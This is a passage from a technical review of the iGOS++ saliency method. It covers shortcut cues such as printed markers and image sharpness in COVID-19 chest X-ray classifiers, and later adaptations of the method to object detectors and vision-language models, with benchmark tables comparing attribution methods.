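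DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Because this method can change the whole image, it can reveal cues that no saliency map has highlighted.

Their classifier lost half of its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining half may have come from shortcuts rather than signs of disease, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either may be linked to COVID-19. So a good result at an outside hospital is useful evidence but does not rule out shortcuts.

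These experiments make the central claim of the iGOS++ study much more believable. They used different networks, partly different data and better controls, and supported the same conclusion about markers. They also suggest that the letter was one of several shortcuts, so a fix aimed only at text was unlikely to be enough.

### Shortcuts that remain without the text

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues cropped their X-rays to the lung area before training, partly to remove dates, letters and arrows near the corners. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

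A network trained on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the United States had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that the cues it had learned tended to indicate the opposite class at the new hospitals. When the training images for both classes came from the same regional health system in Spain, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63, so using more similar sources reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

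Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved the first network's accuracy on new sources by training it further on 80 images of each class from two of those sources. They then used Grad-CAM to check whether the network now relied on signs of disease, but the maps were inconclusive. A finer method such as iGOS++ might have helped, but only if the remaining cue was in a specific part of the image.

Trivedi and colleagues cleaned up COVIDx itself more thoroughly. They blacked out everything except the lungs, including any text outside them, and evened out the contrast of each image. A simple classifier could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.95 before the clean-up. They also tested classifiers built on features from COVID-Net, both on COVIDx and on X-rays from Chinese hospitals.

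| Training on COVID-Net features | AUC on COVIDx | AUC on Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Lungs only, contrast evened out | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Original images, with a penalty for features that reveal the source | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Both repairs lowered the score on COVIDx and raised it on other data, as would be expected if they removed a shortcut that had been raising the score on the original dataset. The COVIDx++ repair caused no such drop, so it is doubtful that removing the text dealt with the main shortcuts in the data, even if it helped with individual images where a letter had misled the network.

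Some shortcuts can't be removed by cutting out part of the image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of them, contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its settings. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. None of the images showed signs of disease, so a network trained to separate the groups could learn only the difference in contrast or sharpness.

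The researchers tested these networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and the same months. The networks could barely separate the two classes, as expected if no such shortcut exists. But on a later and larger version of COVIDx, the sharpness network separated COVID-19 from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognize COVID-19.

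Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on both collections. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The Henry Ford classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside datasets, so its lower test score was a better indication of how it would perform on them.

Removing text leaves these differences in sharpness in place. A saliency map can highlight a letter, but it is poorly suited to showing sharpness, which is a property of the whole image. Sharpness also complicates iGOS++, which treats blur as an absence of evidence. If a classifier uses sharpness to distinguish normal from COVID-19 X-rays, blurring the chest changes that cue as well as hiding the lungs, and restoring a crisp letter brings some sharpness back. This is a specific reason to want the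 missing control patch, although the 2023 results come from a different version of COVIDx and can't show that this happened in 2020.

### Saliency maps in later X-ray studies

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from UK hospitals. On X-rays from Leeds patients, which they had kept out of training, the best design had an AUC of 0.78 and COVID-Net had 0.72. These networks only had to distinguish COVID-19 from everything else, so their scores are not directly comparable with the COVIDx accuracy of about 95%, but they give a more realistic idea of how hard the task is.

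The benchmark supports the case for finer maps. For the best network, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edge of the heart. Maps based on gradients at the input pixels highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and printed annotations. A hospital that looked only at the Grad-CAM maps could have missed these possible shortcuts, just as Khorram and colleagues would have missed the "R" if they had done the same.

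However, some gradient methods highlight strong edges, such as those of wires and letters, regardless of the network. Harkness and colleagues did not test whether removing each device changed the predictions, and they describe the devices only as possible shortcuts. iGOS++ has an advantage here because it hides and reveals pixels as part of its search.

Cropping the X-rays to the lungs again worked poorly. It slightly reduced performance on UK patients, perhaps because it removed annotations that had been helping, and it did not remove the differences in performance between men and women. Some medical devices also lie inside the lung area, so cropping cannot exclude them.

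In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley reported on a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School that compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. Every method did worse than the radiologists. This is a good reason not to rely on a heatmap to show a doctor where the disease is. The result matters less for finding faults in a classifier. If a network relies on a letter printed on the X-ray, its map should highlight that letter, and a test of this kind would mark the map as wrong.

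Some researchers now use heatmaps during training to keep a classifier focused on the lungs. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained a second network to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs, and rewarded the classifier for heatmaps that the second network misclassified as outlines. They report that the classifier focused more on the lungs and was more robust. This method could discourage a classifier from using letters and borders without anyone having to find and erase them, but it can't stop the classifier from using differences in contrast or sharpness within the lungs. It also trains the classifier to produce heatmaps that highlight the lungs, so the heatmaps are no longer an independent check on what the classifier uses.

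## Revisions and extensions of iGOS++, 2021 to 2026

iGOS++ produces one map per prediction, which suits a classifier that relies on one part of the picture. While developing I-GOS, the Oregon State group came across pictures that did not fit this assumption. In a photograph of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but the confidence stayed high when the patch was blurred and the rest of the bus was left visible.

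### Several sufficient regions

To find out how common this is, the group used beam search instead of gradients, as it describes in its 2021 review, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. The group divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7×7 grid and looked for small sets of squares that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Beam search builds up these sets in steps, keeping only the most promising candidates at each one.

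About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set covering at most 20% of the area. About 30% had more than one such set, even when two sets could share at most one square.

This second result is a problem for any single heatmap, because one number per pixel can't show whether the classifier needs two regions together or either one alone. Suppose the front and the back of the bus are each enough on their own. A map that marks only the front doesn't show that the classifier could do without it, and a map that marks both looks the same as one for a classifier that needs both. The two goals of iGOS++ also lead to different maps here, since showing one end of the bus satisfies the insertion goal, while the deletion goal requires blurring both. For the same reason, a map that highlights the lungs on an X-ray does not prove that the classifier would ignore a printed letter.

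The 30% figure depends on the 90% threshold, the permitted overlap and the coarse grid. A finer grid would be more informative but much harder to search, since even a 7×7 grid has about 560 trillion possible sets of squares. On the 7×7 grid, beam search found smaller sufficient regions than I-GOS or Grad-CAM, which suggests that optimisation was still getting stuck in local optima.

### Do the maps help people predict the network?

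The group addressed the problem with the structured attention graph, which shows several sufficient sets for one picture and how the confidence changes when one or two squares are removed from each. In a user study, participants predicted how a network would behave when part of a picture was hidden. Their average accuracy was slightly lower with Grad-CAM and I-GOS maps than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant. The graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%.

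The study did not test iGOS++, and it used only pictures with several sufficient regions, where a single map works worst. Accuracy also depended heavily on the interface. It was only 66% with an earlier version of the graphs, which the group did not count as an improvement, and rose to 86% after the researchers added interactive arrows pointing to the most similar pictures in the graph. Participants still took 70% longer than with heatmaps.

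The group's earlier XNN project reduced a network's internal features to a few concepts and showed a heatmap for each. With this help, non-experts' accuracy at distinguishing similar kinds of gull rose from 56% to 72%. But recognising gulls is a different task from predicting a network's output. In many of the group's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without improving these predictions, and sometimes made them worse.

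After these results, the group argued for a narrower use of iGOS++. Search works better on a coarse grid, but a 7×7 grid is too coarse to isolate something like a printed letter. Optimisation methods such as iGOS++ can still produce high-resolution maps, which *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends for finding faults in a network.

### Object detectors

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2023), in *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++*, adapted the method to networks that draw a box around each object and label it. Blurring part of a picture can change the boxes, so the scores before and after might refer to different objects. For detectors that first propose boxes and then classify them, the researchers kept the proposed box fixed and used only its classification score. The resulting map therefore explains the label but gives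 little information about why the detector drew the box there.

They also replaced the line search, which recalculates scores along the path for every step length it tries. Nesterov's accelerated gradient uses a fixed step length $\alpha$ and adds momentum. With $G(M_k)$ for the full gradient at round $k$, the update is

$$w_{k+1}=M_k-\alpha\,G(M_k),\qquad M_{k+1}=w_{k+1}+\frac{k}{k+3}\,(w_{k+1}-w_k).$$

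The first part is an ordinary gradient step. The second moves the mask further in the direction of its last change, by a fraction that grows from 0 at $k=0$ to one half at $k=3$.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection. The table gives their results for the detector Mask R-CNN, including those for D-RISE, which adapts the random-mask method RISE to detectors.

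| Method and mask resolution | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE, 16×16 | 0.642 | 0.632 | 220 |
| iGOS++ with Nesterov, 16×16 | 0.558 | 0.676 | 62 |
| Grad-CAM, 25×25 | 0.784 | 0.305 | 7 |
| iGOS++ with line search, 25×25 | 0.469 | 0.621 | 138 |
| iGOS++ with Nesterov, 25×25 | 0.464 | 0.629 | 62 |
| iGOS++ with Nesterov, best of four starts, 25×25 | 0.440 | 0.650 | 248 |

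The new update halves the running time at 25×25 and barely changes the scores. Two alternatives, Adam and Nadam, were equally fast but left scattered noise in the maps, and their insertion scores at 25×25 fell to 0.588 and 0.528. On a second detector, YOLOv3-SPP, the accelerated method took 14 seconds instead of 40, but its insertion score from a single start was 0.492, slightly below D-RISE's 0.495.

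The method in the last row of the table starts from four masks, each singling out a different cell of a 2×2 grid. If a detector can recognise an object from different parts, different starts may lead to different maps. For an elephant and a truck, Jiang and colleagues found several regions that each gave more than 80% confidence. Using several starts brings some of the benefit of beam search to finer maps, though four can't guarantee finding every sufficient region. The scores in that row are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept whichever of the four maps had the largest gap between insertion and deletion, while the other methods had one attempt.

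In one picture, the detector drew a correct box around a person, but the map highlighted the head of one person and the feet of another, a fault that could not be seen from the detector's output. In another picture, the detector labelled a bus as a truck, and the map highlighted the railings on its roof. These are selected examples, so they show that such faults occur but not how often.

### Models that answer in sentences

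A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, so it has no single class score to raise or lower. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), Xing, Kuo and colleagues, including Li, built a score from the words in the answer that depend on the picture.

Such a model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends partly on those before it. If it has started to write "Leonardo da Vinci", it can finish the name without looking at the painting. To find the tokens that do need the picture, the researchers compared the probability of each token $a_t$ given the original picture $I_0$ and given a fully blurred one $\tilde I_0$, with the question $Q$ and the preceding tokens unchanged:

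$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},I_0,Q)-\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde I_0,Q).$$

This is the log-likelihood ratio. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.01 has a ratio of about 4.1, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.97 has a ratio of about 0.02. The method keeps tokens whose ratio is above a threshold, but excludes the first token of the answer, which often only determines the sentence structure. The score $f$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

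The search then minimises

$$f\big(\Phi(I_0,M)\big)-f\big(\Phi(I_0,1-M)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert1-M\rVert_1+\lambda_2e^{-\gamma t}\lVert1-M\rVert_2+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{BTV}(M),$$

where $t$ now counts the steps of the search. There is only one mask, which serves both goals. The new term with $\lambda_2$ is based on the squares of the mask's departures from 1. It makes the objective smoother at the start, to keep the search out of poor solutions, and then fades away.

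Xing and colleagues compared the maps with Grad-CAM and with IIA, a method that repeatedly integrates gradients inside the network. They rescaled the scores using the model's scores on the original and blurred pictures. The table shows results on two question sets, MMVP and MMStar.

| Model and questions | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, IIA | Deletion, Xing and colleagues | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, IIA | Insertion, Xing and colleagues |
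|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | 0.679 | 0.401 | 0.366 | 0.441 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 0.689 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.372 | 0.870 | 0.953 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMVP | 0.341 | 0.576 | 0.305 | 0.501 | 0.551 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMStar | 0.406 | 0.621 | 0.317 | 0.550 | 0.578 | 0.870 |

The new method scores best in every comparison, but like the original iGOS++, it has the advantage of optimising what the tests measure. IIA scores nearly as well on LLaVA-1.5 but much worse on LLaVA-OneVision, which processes pictures at several resolutions. It could not be applied to a third model, Cambrian, which combines several image encoders. The new method worked on all three models because it needs only gradients and a mask on the input picture.

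These scores cover only the questions for which the picture clearly affected every model's answer, 35% of MMVP and 47% of MMStar. For about a quarter of the MMVP questions, LLaVA-1.5's answer lost less than 30% of its probability when the picture was completely blurred. If an answer hardly depends on the picture, a map can't show which parts of the picture led to it, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation may fail in such cases.

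They also inspected 100 samples by eye and found some in which the answer was correct but the map highlighted irrelevant regions. Cambrian, for example, did well on counting questions, but its maps often highlighted areas that made little sense to a person. The model may have been right for the wrong reason, which accuracy alone would not reveal, or the map may have been wrong or shown only one of several sufficient regions. Hiding the highlighted region and checking whether each answer changed would help to tell these explanations apart.

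### Why one mask worked in 2025

The return to one mask seems to contradict the 2020 experiments on ResNet50, where a single mask did much worse at 28×28. When Xing and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5, a single mask did only very slightly worse.

| Questions | Deletion, one mask | Deletion, two masks | Insertion, one mask | Insertion, two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
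| MMStar | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 | 0.383 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Xing and colleagues chose one mask because it was faster, taking 7.4 seconds per sample compared with 19.1 for two masks. Two masks still scored better in five of the six comparisons.

The fading term can't explain why one mask now works so well, because removing it lowered the insertion score only from 0.811 to 0.794 on MMVP and did not change it on the other two sets. A more likely reason is the switch from a class probability to a log probability. A class probability is almost flat when it is close to zero, so a search that starts with a poor mask gets little guidance, while a log probability keeps changing as the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The models, penalty weights and selection of questions also differ, and no experiment separates these causes. The 2025 result therefore doesn't justify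 dropping the second mask when explaining an ordinary classifier.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Singh and Namboodiri object to a different part of the design, the size penalty, because its weight has to be tuned for each dataset. Their method, from *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024), searches for an ordering of the pixels and tests it with a series of masks that reveal more and more of the picture. The series covers all sizes, so the method needs no size penalty. It also avoids the intermediate pictures on the iGOS++ path, which are partly blurred almost everywhere. The objection is reasonable, but they compare their maps with those of iGOS++ only by eye, so there is no evidence that removing the penalty gives better scores.

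In 2026 tests by Trędowicz and colleagues, iGOS++ did much better than in their 10% test when they removed the most relevant pixels first and again filled the gaps by interpolation. The average confidence, where lower is better, was 27.4 and 27.9 on the two networks. iGOS++ ranked third of ten methods on one network and second of nine on the other, well ahead of their own method, SEAMS, which scored 39.7 and 39.2.

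Their control experiments also cast doubt on the 10% test. On a smaller network, a random scatter of pixels kept 51.6% confidence, while the plain integrated gradient kept 28.3% and a solid box in the centre kept 13.5%. Interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from evenly scattered pixels, so the test favours scattered maps over the smooth patches that iGOS++ is designed to produce. This probably explains part of iGOS++'s poor result. SEAMS still kept 58.8%, more than the random scatter, so a compact map can do well on the test.

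The least favourable results for iGOS++ come from vision-language models. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided each picture into 64 regions and compared iGOS++ with methods that search for the best regions directly. They used POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture, and tried to repair wrong answers on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels.

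| Model and test | Deletion, iGOS++ | Deletion, greedy search | Insertion, iGOS++ | Insertion, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE | 0.754 | 0.371 | 0.775 | 0.931 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RePOPE | 0.387 | 0.128 | 0.372 | 0.806 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | 0.759 | 0.484 | 0.788 | 0.915 |
| LLaVA-1.5, RePOPE | 0.378 | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.768 |

The deletion and insertion scores for iGOS++ are almost equal. A random ranking would produce the same result, since removing a random 30% of the regions leaves the same sort of picture as revealing a random 70%. In this test, the maps contained almost no useful information about which regions mattered.

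Xing and colleagues had obtained 0.366 and 0.811 on the same LLaVA-1.5 model, so the setting must matter a great deal. They had adapted the method to vision-language models and left out questions the model could answer without the picture. Gu and colleagues list the original iGOS++ as their baseline. On RePOPE the model starts with a wrong answer, so its confidence in the correct one is low, and iGOS++ is known to work badly when confidence is low. On POPE even an almost random ranking scored high, which suggests that the models were often confident with much of the picture hidden.

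Gu and colleagues also tested whether showing the model only selected regions could correct its wrong answers on RePOPE. iGOS++ succeeded in 72.6% of cases on Qwen and 70.3% on LLaVA, even though it could try larger and larger parts of its ranking. Their method, TRACE, used a single mask of ten regions and succeeded in 94.4% and 96.0% of cases, respectively. TRACE tries up to 160 masks and gradually favours the regions that appear in the best ones. It needs no gradients and used 7.2 GB of memory on Qwen, while iGOS++ used 35.2 GB, or 18.4 GB after memory-saving changes.

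TRACE is clearly better at correcting answers. But a mask that makes a model answer correctly does not necessarily show why it answered wrongly on the full image. The search also uses only 64 regions, so it could miss a fault as small as a printed letter.
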